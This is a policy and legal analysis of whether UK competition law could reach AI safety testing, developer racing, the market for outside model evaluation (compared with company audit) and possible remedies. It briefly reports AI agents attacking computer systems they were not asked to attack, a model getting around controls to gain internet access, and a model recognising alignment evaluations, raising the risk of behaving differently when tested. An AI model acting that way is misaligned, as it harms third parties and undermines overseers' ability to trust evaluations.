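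Such clauses can be reasonable, because holding back a model may achieve little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. The clauses show that developers consider rivals' conduct when deciding how careful to be, but not that any developer has cut a test for that reason.

Anthropic's record in 2026 is stronger evidence. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed he would probably support one. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*). In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It later said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

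In September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, in an essay also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack. He also wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom".

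Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which it would do by itself. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. Third, there would be coordination with other governments. Anthropic was thus willing to accept scrutiny alone but wanted its rivals to slow down with it, much as a company facing a coordination failure would.

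A market leader might also make this argument for commercial reasons, since a general slowdown could protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

That suspicion applies less easily to employees. More than 1,000 people who work at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Their request fits the 20% version of the example, in which labs want an order, better than the 2% version. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and employees may care more about catastrophe than shareholders do.

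Direct evidence about testing is scarcer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom, and cites a July 2024 report in *The Washington Post* in which OpenAI employees said the company had "failed" its first test on safety. Such accounts can identify a problem at one company, but they cannot show how common it is or whether pressure from rivals caused it.

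### Signs of restraint

If racing were as strong as the bleakest models suggest, no developer would slow down alone. Several did in 2026.

In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he wanted, which would include audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

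In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These decisions show that a developer can tolerate some delay. They are weaker evidence that developers will protect outsiders even when doing so hurts their own interests, because each company also had private reasons to act. Anthropic would suffer if someone stole its model weights, and OpenAI could hardly ignore a model that had got around its controls.

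The pauses were also short. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A company's willingness to lose six weeks is weak evidence that it would give up years.

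Developers also have commercial reasons to be safe. Amodei believes competition can produce a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice forces others to follow. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is an interested party's account, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. It would do less to spread a precaution that costs billions of dollars in lost sales.

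Competition between the businesses that use AI models may also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the developer may invest too little, because it does not receive all the value that its safety work creates for others. The pressure to invest in safety is therefore weakest when frontier developers decide how to train and test a model.

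Public evidence clearly shows that rivalry affects how fast developers are willing to go, though they have still made short delays on their own. It is much less certain how often rivalry has led them to cut safety tests. The CMA could investigate this directly by compelling developers to hand over their testing schedules and records of release decisions, then checking whether tests became shorter after a rival announced a launch.

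## Whether the legal tests can reach safety harms

The CMA could probably use its present power against one cause of weak testing, which is that buyers cannot tell how carefully a developer has tested its model. It probably could not use the power against racing as such, or to protect people who never buy AI. Four cases show where the limits lie:

- Hidden testing: business buyers cannot tell how well developers tested their models, so developers compete on capability alone.
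- The hospital attack: criminals use a model to shut down the computers of a hospital that never bought it.
- The in-house model: a developer uses a dangerous model for its own research and never sells it.
- Shortened tests: every developer shortens its testing because its rivals did.

### A market and a feature

An investigation has to concern a market for goods or services in the United Kingdom. "General-purpose AI models supplied to businesses" would qualify, even though developers sell the same models worldwide. The hospital attack also involves a market, because somebody supplied the model the criminals used, although the hospital did not buy it.

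The in-house model is harder to reach, because its developer does not supply it to anyone. But section 131 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* covers a supplier's conduct "whether or not in the market concerned". If the developer sells an older model in Britain, its in-house use of a newer one could count as a feature of the market for the older model. The section also covers buyers' conduct, so a developer that sells nothing in Britain but rents a British data centre might be part of a market for computing. The section does not cover a company that neither buys nor sells anything in Britain.

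The other cases easily meet this requirement. Failing to act counts as conduct, which covers both developers who do not publish comparable test results and buyers who never ask for them. Shortening tests is conduct by several suppliers, even though none of them meant to weaken safety across the industry.

### Whether racing distorts competition

Most of the argument against racing fails at the next element, harm to competition. A developer that cuts a month of testing to release before its rivals is competing on speed. The usual benchmark is the same market without the suspected feature. If the feature is that developers respond to each other's release dates, the market without it would be less competitive, because developers would ignore each other. The island's petrol stations also watched each other closely, but that led to higher prices, whereas racing between developers gets customers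 newer models sooner.

The Act's wording could still cover some safety harms. It applies where a feature "prevents, restricts or distorts" competition, so competition can be intense and still be distorted. Suppose a developer could spend £20 million on tests that would save its business customers £50 million in leaked data and faulty code. If customers could tell a tested model from an untested one, they would pay more for the tested one and the developer would run the tests. Because they cannot, competition pushes the developer to save the £20 million by skipping tests that are worth more to customers than they cost.

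The funerals investigation supports this reasoning, since bereaved families could not see how well funeral directors looked after the dead. The interim findings on dentistry also support it. Cardell reported that patients often cannot put the usual competitive pressure on practices.

Developers would reply that a bank, unlike a grieving family, can employ people to test a model, demand results as a condition of the contract, and switch to another supplier. Small firms may benefit too, because developers often sell the same model to everyone. An inquiry group would need to find out how many large buyers make such demands and whether developers change anything in response. Even a large bank may struggle to detect a fault that appears once in a million uses.

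Whether the competition test covers shortened testing therefore depends on why developers shorten it. If they can do so only because buyers do not notice, this is the hidden-testing problem on a larger scale, and the competition test can probably deal with it. If buyers know about the shorter testing and still prefer to have the new model in March rather than May, competition is giving them what they want, so the competition test is not met, however dangerous the model is to other people.

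### Harm to customers

Once a group finds harm to competition, it may also remedy the resulting harm to customers. Section 134 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* includes harm that "may be expected to result", so the group would not have to wait for an accident. For hidden testing, the harm to customers is lower quality, meaning models that leak clients' data or give unreliable answers.

The hospital attack could meet the test even though the hospital and its patients are not the developer's customers, because section 134 covers lower quality or less choice in any British market, not only the one under investigation. Patients whose operations the hospital cancels get a worse service. They may be customers even if the taxpayer pays, since the Competition Commission blocked a merger of two NHS hospital trusts in 2013 partly because patients would have had less choice.

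To meet the legal test, the patients' loss has to result from harm to competition, but the attack succeeded because the model had weak safeguards against criminal use. Ordinary customers would have little reason to pay for stronger safeguards, even with perfect information. Ending secrecy about testing would therefore protect the hospital only from faults that also worry paying customers, such as a flaw that lets an outsider take control of an AI agent.

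The Act also lets a group weigh the benefits that customers get from racing, such as earlier innovation, but contains no equivalent instruction to count the harm to outsiders. Suppose an order would delay each new model by eight weeks. Customers would lose £40 million by waiting and gain £10 million from fewer faults, while expected harm to outsiders would fall by £200 million. Society would be £170 million better off, but customers, whose gains and losses are the ones section 134 mentions, would be £30 million worse off.

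### Arguments for a wide reading

The most promising argument for a wide reading is that safety is part of a product's quality. A car with a 1% chance of brake failure is a worse car when somebody buys it, even if the brakes never fail. Similarly, an inquiry group would have to prove that competition was more likely than not distorted, and that customers were getting a riskier product as a result, but not that an AI accident was more likely than not.

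This can cover some harm to outsiders, because customers sometimes care about other people. Shoppers pay extra for Fairtrade coffee, and a company might pay extra for a model that criminals could not easily misuse, if only to protect its reputation. But the harm then counts only as much as customers value avoiding it. If 10,000 business customers would each pay £1,000 for better safeguards, the safeguards count for £10 million, even if they would prevent £1 billion of expected damage to everybody else.

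Another argument relies on future customers, whom section 134 protects as well as present ones. Almost anyone in Britain might use an AI product one day, so the hospital's patients are probably future customers of some developer. A serious accident could also lead governments to withdraw useful models, leaving those customers with less choice. The Act recognises this loss of choice as a harm. Oddly, the group could then count a patient's lost access to a chatbot but not the patient's death, unless it could describe the death as a lower quality of hospital care.

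The precautionary principle, which Lianos wants competition authorities to apply, could help when evidence is uncertain. One version uses "precautionary defaults", simplified assumptions that a regulator makes when it lacks information. For example, the CMA might assume that a developer that halved its testing time had made its product worse, unless the developer could explain the change, perhaps by showing that it had automated the tests. The British Act contains no such presumption, so the CMA could use one to decide where to look but probably could not base an adverse finding on it.

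Precaution might justify acting on weaker evidence that AI developers are damaging competition, but it does not extend the legal tests to other harms, such as an attack on a hospital. Lianos accepts that competition law alone will not be enough to deal with all the threats from new technologies.

### Arguments for a narrow reading

British courts require public bodies to use a power for the purposes of the Act that created it. The CMA's general duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. If it ordered eight more weeks of testing mainly to prevent attacks on hospitals, a developer could argue in the Competition Appeal Tribunal that the CMA was using a competition power for another purpose. Including a few paragraphs about product quality in the final report might not be enough to defend the order.

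The history helps the developer, because Parliament replaced the broad test of 1973 with a closed list of harms to customers. A court would probably assume that Parliament meant to leave other harms out. The list soon became part of ordinary practice too, when the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, repeated it in its guidance, *Market investigation references*.

Legal certainty is another reason for caution. If injury to outsiders were enough, the CMA could investigate fast food because obesity burdens the health service, or fast cars because they kill pedestrians. Companies could not predict which social problem might lead to an order against them. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Response to Consultation by Department for Business & Trade* (2026) makes a related point about the proposed consumer test. It argues that a finding that competition is impaired justifies powers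 strong enough to break up a company, and that economists have established methods for making such a finding.

The narrow reading better describes the present law on harm to outsiders. Even on that reading, the argument about quality falls within the competition test as long as the inquiry group can show that buyers want safer models and cannot identify them.

### The precedent of environmental harm

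Competition lawyers have already argued about whether harm to people outside the market can count, mostly over climate change. The question arises when firms agree to adopt greener practices and prices rise as a result. Under section 9 of the Competition Act 1998, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if, among other conditions, it brings benefits and consumers get "a fair share" of them. Authorities have usually taken "consumers" to mean buyers of the products in question.

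In its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, the CMA relaxed this rule for agreements that combat climate change, saying it would count the benefits to all UK consumers. Suppose delivery companies agree to stop using diesel vans. Each year, this adds £10 million to the cost of parcels and produces climate benefits worth £2 million to parcel customers and £30 million to other UK consumers. The agreement fails under the usual rule because parcel customers lose £8 million overall, but it could pass under the climate rule because the total benefit of £32 million exceeds the cost.

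The CMA justified the exception by citing the extraordinary scale of the threat and Britain's binding climate commitments. It kept the usual rule for other environmental benefits, such as protecting wildlife. Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe can make the same argument about scale, but Britain has no AI safety statute comparable to the Climate Change Act 2008.

Some critics thought the guidance too narrow, since section 9 gives no reason to treat carbon emissions differently from river pollution. Others doubted that the Act allowed such an exception at all. The guidance does not bind the courts, although the CMA said it would not fine firms that followed it in good faith. Even before it appeared, the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren had warned that companies would offer the smallest environmental benefit that would get them permission to restrict competition,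 and that governments would have an excuse not to regulate.

Other authorities chose different limits. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only if the product's buyers overlap substantially with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Austria instead amended its cartel law, which since 2021 has treated consumers as getting a fair share of the benefits if an agreement contributes substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy.

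The CMA has since given informal advice on several proposals, including a plan by the environmental charity WWF for supermarkets to encourage their suppliers to set climate targets. No British court appears to have ruled on the climate exception. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge in Texas allowed most of a lawsuit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street to proceed in August 2025. A group of states had accused the three firms of using their shareholdings and climate commitments to reduce coal production.

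The British precedent gives only limited support for using market investigations in this way. The guidance allows benefits to outsiders to excuse an otherwise unlawful agreement, whereas a safety order would use harm to outsiders to create a power over firms that had done nothing unlawful. A court would probably want much clearer words from Parliament before accepting that. The guidance would be more useful if developers agreed among themselves to test for longer. The CMA could then reason by analogy that the benefit to all British consumers should count in the agreement's favour. This would not require a market investigation, but the developers would have to agree first.

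### The same cases under the other tests

The proposed consumer test would help most with shortened safety testing, because the CMA would no longer have to show that vigorous competition amounted to a distortion of competition. The CMA supported the change in its response to the government's consultation, arguing that a market can fail consumers even when "competition functions effectively". Its examples were "loyalty penalties", in-app purchases by children and payday loans that borrowers keep rolling over. In each case, the person harmed is a customer or a member of the customer's family.

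The present wording for market studies could go further. The statute's chapter on *Market Studies and market investigation references* allows the CMA to consider whether something about the supply of goods or services "has or may have effects adverse to the interests of consumers". This does not limit the harm to price, quality, choice and innovation, and it does not expressly limit "consumers" to people who buy the goods concerned. It could therefore cover risks to the lives of hospital patients, for example, since they are consumers of some goods or services and their interests presumably include their safety.

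A court might read the phrase more narrowly, as meaning the consumers of the product under study. But the CMA already has a reasonable basis for opening a market study into how developers test the models they sell, since those models can harm the people who use them. It could compel the companies to hand over their test records, and it could recommend a law to ministers, though its power to order changes on safety is narrower than its power to investigate.

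The difficulty in the insurance example would also arise here, because consumers benefit from early releases but are also harmed by poor testing. Harm to business buyers might count only if it reached their own customers, as when a bank's chatbot leaks account details.

Opponents' alternatives would remove most of the difference. Cleary Gottlieb suggested letting the CMA open a review over harm to consumers but impose orders only after finding harm to competition. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted any single test to require harm to competition that harms consumers. That would be stricter than the current law. The summary of the Competition Reform Bill, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026), promised faster action on "competition problems", which is at most weak evidence that the government will keep the present test.

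Germany's law fits shortened safety tests less well than hidden testing. It lists uniform behaviour by firms as an example of a malfunctioning market, but it does so because such behaviour suggests that firms have stopped competing, and developers who all shorten their tests are competing hard. Hidden testing leaves buyers unable to compare how developers test their models. That problem might even meet the law's three-year requirement, since it could persist from one model to the next.

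The ministerial route in Britain also depends on a finding of harm to competition. A wave of attacks on hospitals might well fall under the existing ground of national security. Other incidents would need a new ground, but under section 153 (*Specified considerations*), the order adding it can apply to a case already under way. The minister could choose a stronger remedy to protect hospitals if the same poor testing also harmed competition, but could not impose any remedy if it harmed only hospitals.

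| Case | British competition test | Proposed consumer test | Germany, section 32f | British ministerial route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden testing | Probably yes | Probably yes, if the harm reaches consumers | Possibly, if the problem lasts | Probably yes, and safety can affect the remedy |
| Hospital attack | No, unless weak competition caused it | Unclear, because the patients did not buy the model | No | Only if the same feature harms competition |
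| In-house model | Almost certainly not | Probably not, because nobody supplies it | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Shortened tests | Only if buyers cannot see the difference | Possibly, if consumers lose more than they gain | Probably not | Only if the practice also harms competition |

### The smallest change that would close the gap

Parliament could add physical injury to the list of harms in section 134, or a minister could add AI safety to section 153 without a new Act. Either of these small amendments would let safety influence the remedy in a hidden-testing case. But the inquiry group would still have to find harm to competition first, so it could not issue an order against shortened tests that buyers knew about and accepted.

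The Act therefore needs a second kind of adverse finding. One sentence could supply it:

> A feature of a market for specified goods or services also has an adverse effect if it discourages suppliers from taking reasonable precautions and so creates a material risk of serious harm to people in the United Kingdom, whether or not they are customers.

Shortened tests would meet this definition if one developer's haste discouraged the others from testing properly. The hospital attack would also meet it if developers neglected safeguards because their customers would not pay for them. A single careless developer would not be enough, so the power would remain a tool for markets rather than a general product safety law. Ministers would specify the goods or services in an order that both Houses of Parliament had to approve, so companies in other industries would not be affected unless Parliament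 approved an order covering them.

Section 131 would need matching words so that the CMA could refer a market on this ground, and section 134 would need them so that the inquiry group could order remedies. The group should also have to weigh the reduction in harm to outsiders against anything customers lost. In the eight-week example, counting that reduction would turn a loss of £30 million into a gain of £170 million.

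Covering the in-house model would require one more clause, treating a developer as supplying a specified AI system when it uses the system itself. The EU's AI Act provides a precedent, since its definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". The British clause would have to specify whether it covered models running on computers abroad. If it excluded them, a developer could avoid the clause by doing its research in another country.

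If the Competition Reform Bill adopts the consumer test, Parliament could make a smaller change. For specified products, it could define consumers to include anyone in the United Kingdom whose safety the product puts at risk. The clause on in-house models would still be necessary, and the Bill would have to make clear that a benefit to buyers does not offset a serious danger to everyone else.

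## The market for AI evaluation and the precedent of company audit

A race between AI developers fits the competition test poorly because racing is a form of competition. Too little evaluation fits it better because outside evaluators sell a service to the developers whose models they test. Those developers set most of the terms of access. British authorities have already investigated a similar market, company audit, in which the client chooses and pays the auditor while investors and the public rely on the result.

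### Who evaluates frontier models

The specialist evaluators are few and small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that together they probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, had between 21 and 50 employees. Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart.

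Larger firms are now entering the market. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If they do, each will spend an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget.

There seem to be no public figures for frontier developers' total spending on internal and external evaluation, so nobody outside the companies can work out what share of a model's budget goes on testing it. Figures for outside evaluators' time are easier to find. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months.

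Three assessments in 2026 gave evaluators a place inside the company:

| Assessment | Staff and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Evaluators could not query the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

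The longest of these amounts to about 27 weeks of one person's work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person still found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during the shorter, three-week visit in March. More testing would probably find others.

This does not prove that developers spend too little on testing. They do most of it themselves, and a week of testing inside a company may be more useful than a month with ordinary customer access. Only the companies' own budgets and test schedules could settle the question.

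### Who pays and who grants access

Payments from developers and donations fund most private evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. But it accepts large amounts of free computing credit from the companies whose models it tests.

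A developer therefore cannot threaten to cut METR's fees, but it can refuse METR access. Most evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has, and those given more usually sign confidential, one-off contracts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a long-standing problem with supposedly external assessments, in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, decides what the assessor examines, and may be able to block bad results.

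Competition between evaluators could make this worse. Suppose two evaluators each charge £1 million. One wants ten weeks and the right to publish its findings, while the other will finish in two weeks and let the developer approve the report. A developer in a hurry would hire the second, so the first would have to relax its terms or lose the work. A bank that later bought the model would know only that an outsider had tested it.

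Evaluation could probably count as a market under the Enterprise Act. The Act's definition of supplying a service includes work done to order, which may cover evaluators who charge nothing. It excludes work under a contract of employment, so the developers' own testers are not suppliers. The developers are customers, so the terms they insist on can count as a feature of the market. If those terms weaken evaluation and leave a British bank with a worse model, the Act can cover the bank's loss even though the bank never bought an evaluation.

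An order justified by the bank's loss might also protect people who never buy AI. An evaluator with better access could check in one visit for faults that leak account details and for weak safeguards against attacks on hospitals. But the bank's loss could not justify a much more expensive order aimed mainly at protecting hospitals.

Geography is a bigger difficulty, because much of the most important testing takes place in California, between American companies and American non-profits. Part of the market is British, since the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind are in London and several private evaluators work in Britain. But an inquiry group would still have to explain how terms agreed in San Francisco affect competition in the United Kingdom.

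### What evaluators may publish

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains the terms. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of that information.

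METR needed to stay on good terms with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgment. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That was a reasonable concession to get four rivals to take part, but a customer choosing between their models needs comparisons above all.

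METR has nevertheless criticised companies in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had found that the company's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models generally presented the evidence clearly.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later in the year. A METR team worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, although Anthropic could require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its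 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

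Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how it had sped up its research would help rivals and might intensify the race. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers would have to trust METR to notice and object. There is some evidence that METR would do so. On the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

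### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

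The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

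The public accounts do not settle who was right. A developer must be able to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees say less to evaluators if the rules on talking to them are vague. There is a similar risk in aviation, where American regulators let some Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on their behalf. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of such employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

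An inquiry group could compare developers' rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, and examine whether those rules make evaluations less useful to the people who rely on them. It would have no power to decide whether OpenAI treated the three fairly.

### The investigation into company audit

The Office of Fair Trading referred the audit of large companies to the Competition Commission in October 2011, and the Commission reported two years later. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited almost all of the FTSE 350, the largest companies listed in London. Among the top 100 companies, 67% had kept the same auditor for more than ten years and 31% for more than 20.

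The Commission found that companies could not easily judge a rival auditor's quality in advance and that changing auditor took a lot of senior managers' time. Existing auditors therefore faced little pressure. It also found that auditors tended to compete to satisfy executives rather than shareholders, even though the audit exists to help shareholders check what executives tell them.

That second finding is the closest legal precedent for AI evaluation. The Commission applied the Enterprise Act test that the CMA now uses, and accepted that competition can be harmful when sellers try to please the wrong people. But shareholders own the company that buys the audit, so they are much closer to customers than a bank is when it relies on a test of somebody else's model.

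An order in force from January 2015 required FTSE 350 companies to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years, though the Commission had provisionally proposed five. The order also put each company's audit committee, made up of non-executive directors, in charge of negotiating the auditor's fee and the scope of the work. Lenders could no longer require a borrower to use one of the four large firms. The Commission decided against forcing companies to change auditor, but EU rules that applied from 2016 required them to change, usually after 20 years at most.

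Many companies then switched auditors. Barclays, for example, replaced PwC after about 120 years. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the British order, because the EU rules pushed companies in the same direction. Most of the work that moved went from one large firm to another, and in 2018 the Big Four still audited 97% of the FTSE 350.

### The 2019 study and what followed

In January 2018 the construction company Carillion collapsed. KPMG, which had audited it for 19 years and earned £29 million in fees, had approved its accounts less than a year earlier. The CMA opened a market study that October and finished it in six months. It found that companies still chose their own auditors, and often looked for a good "cultural fit" rather than someone who would challenge them.

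The CMA made three main proposals in April 2019. Most FTSE 350 companies would appoint two auditors, at least one from outside the big four. The big firms would run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and a regulator would supervise audit committees.

Because this was a market study, the CMA could only recommend these changes. It could have referred the market for a second full investigation, but chose to rely on the government to legislate. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), got the firms to separate audit from consulting without a new law, and gave them until June 2024 to finish. In 2023 it also published a minimum standard for audit committees.

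In 2021 ministers replaced the proposal for two auditors with a milder version in which a smaller firm would do part of the audit. The government promised a draft Bill on audit reform in 2024 and abandoned it in January 2026. The Commission's order bound companies within 15 months of its report, whereas the CMA's most ambitious proposal had achieved nothing after almost seven years. If the CMA studied AI evaluation and left the remedies to Parliament, they too might never take effect.

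### Whether audits improved

FRC inspectors grade a sample of audits each year, and an audit meets their standard if it is good or needs only limited improvement. In 2017/18, 73% of the FTSE 350 audits they inspected met this standard, down from 81% a year earlier. In a wider sample of the largest firms' audits, the share rose from 67% in 2019/20 to 77% in 2022/23.

Little of that rise can be attributed to the tendering order. Quality had fallen three years after the order took effect, and the later recovery followed heavier fines, closer supervision and the firms' own spending on audit. Inspectors also pick riskier audits to review and change their priorities from year to year, so the figures do not measure the quality of all audits.

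Bringing in more competitors did not guarantee better audits either. At BDO and Mazars, two of the firms best placed to challenge the big four, fewer than half of the audits inspected in 2023/24 met the standard. Both firms may have taken on difficult clients faster than they could train staff. AI evaluators could have the same problem if an order suddenly multiplied demand for their work.

### How far the comparison holds

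AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest as company audit, and the history of audit suggests that the conflict can persist even when the evaluator is a large and profitable firm. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Accenture advises businesses on using AI and is preparing to evaluate the models they use. Anthropic presents this advisory work as useful experience, but it could also give Accenture a reason to avoid findings that would discourage its clients from using AI.

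Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine. In company audit, the law imposes rules of this kind and a regulator enforces them, whereas in AI evaluation they are mostly voluntary commitments.

Audit also has settled standards. An accountant who signs an opinion has followed published rules about evidence, and readers know roughly what the opinion means, though many overestimate an auditor's ability to detect fraud. AI evaluation has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues regard METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, though METR has not claimed to be an auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers much of the talk about auditing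 premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Cotra's objection is strongest for the largest risks and weaker for simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran, or whether an evaluator saw the final version of a model. An inquiry group could ask for reliable answers to these questions before anyone agrees on how to measure the chance of a catastrophe.

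The law also requires large British companies to be audited, so a company that dislikes its auditor can switch to another but cannot avoid scrutiny. AI developers in Britain have no equivalent duty to undergo evaluation, so a rule that only improved the terms of voluntary evaluations might lead some developers to stop inviting evaluators. Other places have begun to require outside scrutiny. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues explain.

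The users of a company audit are easier to identify than the users of an AI evaluation. Shareholders receive the auditor's report and vote on the auditor's appointment. The users of an AI evaluation include business customers, insurers, governments and people who may never hear of the model. They cannot vote on who evaluates it, and they need different information from one another. An insurer may want an estimate of likely losses, while a hospital needs to know which attacks to prepare for.

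Regular tendering would also achieve less in a market with so few evaluators. If a developer needs a test for biological risks and only two or three organisations can do it well, a compulsory change of evaluator could replace an expert with a beginner. Evaluators need time to understand a company's internal systems, and a new team would have to learn them from the beginning.

The most fundamental difference between company audit and AI evaluation is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. Dishonest managers can deceive an auditor, but the accounts do not change when somebody reads them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes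 a good result harder to trust. Cotra adds that training may just teach models to do well on the tests.

Neither better contracts nor more competition between evaluators would solve that problem. Deeper access might help, because evaluators inside a company can study records of what a model did during months of ordinary work, when there were fewer cues that it might be under test. A market investigation could address developers' control over that access. But working out what can be inferred from those records about a more capable model is a scientific problem, and an order cannot ensure that it is solved by a set date.

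## What an order to frontier developers could require

If an inquiry group found harm to competition in the sale or testing of AI models, its order could contain only the kinds of requirement listed in *Enterprise Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002), plus incidental details to make them work. Most of the list covers ordinary competition remedies, such as ending agreements, controlling prices and splitting up businesses, but a few paragraphs are broad enough to cover safety measures too.

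### Safety measures and the statutory list

| Measure | Nearest power in Schedule 8 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Paragraph 17, on publishing information about goods or services | Yes |
| Access for outside evaluators | Paragraphs 3 and 10, on supplying services and not withholding them | Yes for models on sale, probably for others |
| A common testing standard | Paragraph 10, on supplying "to a particular standard" | Yes for models on sale |
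| A minimum testing period before release | Paragraph 10, on supplying "in a particular manner" | Probably |
| A limit on the pace of training | Only paragraph 20, on national security | Almost certainly not, unless a minister intervenes |

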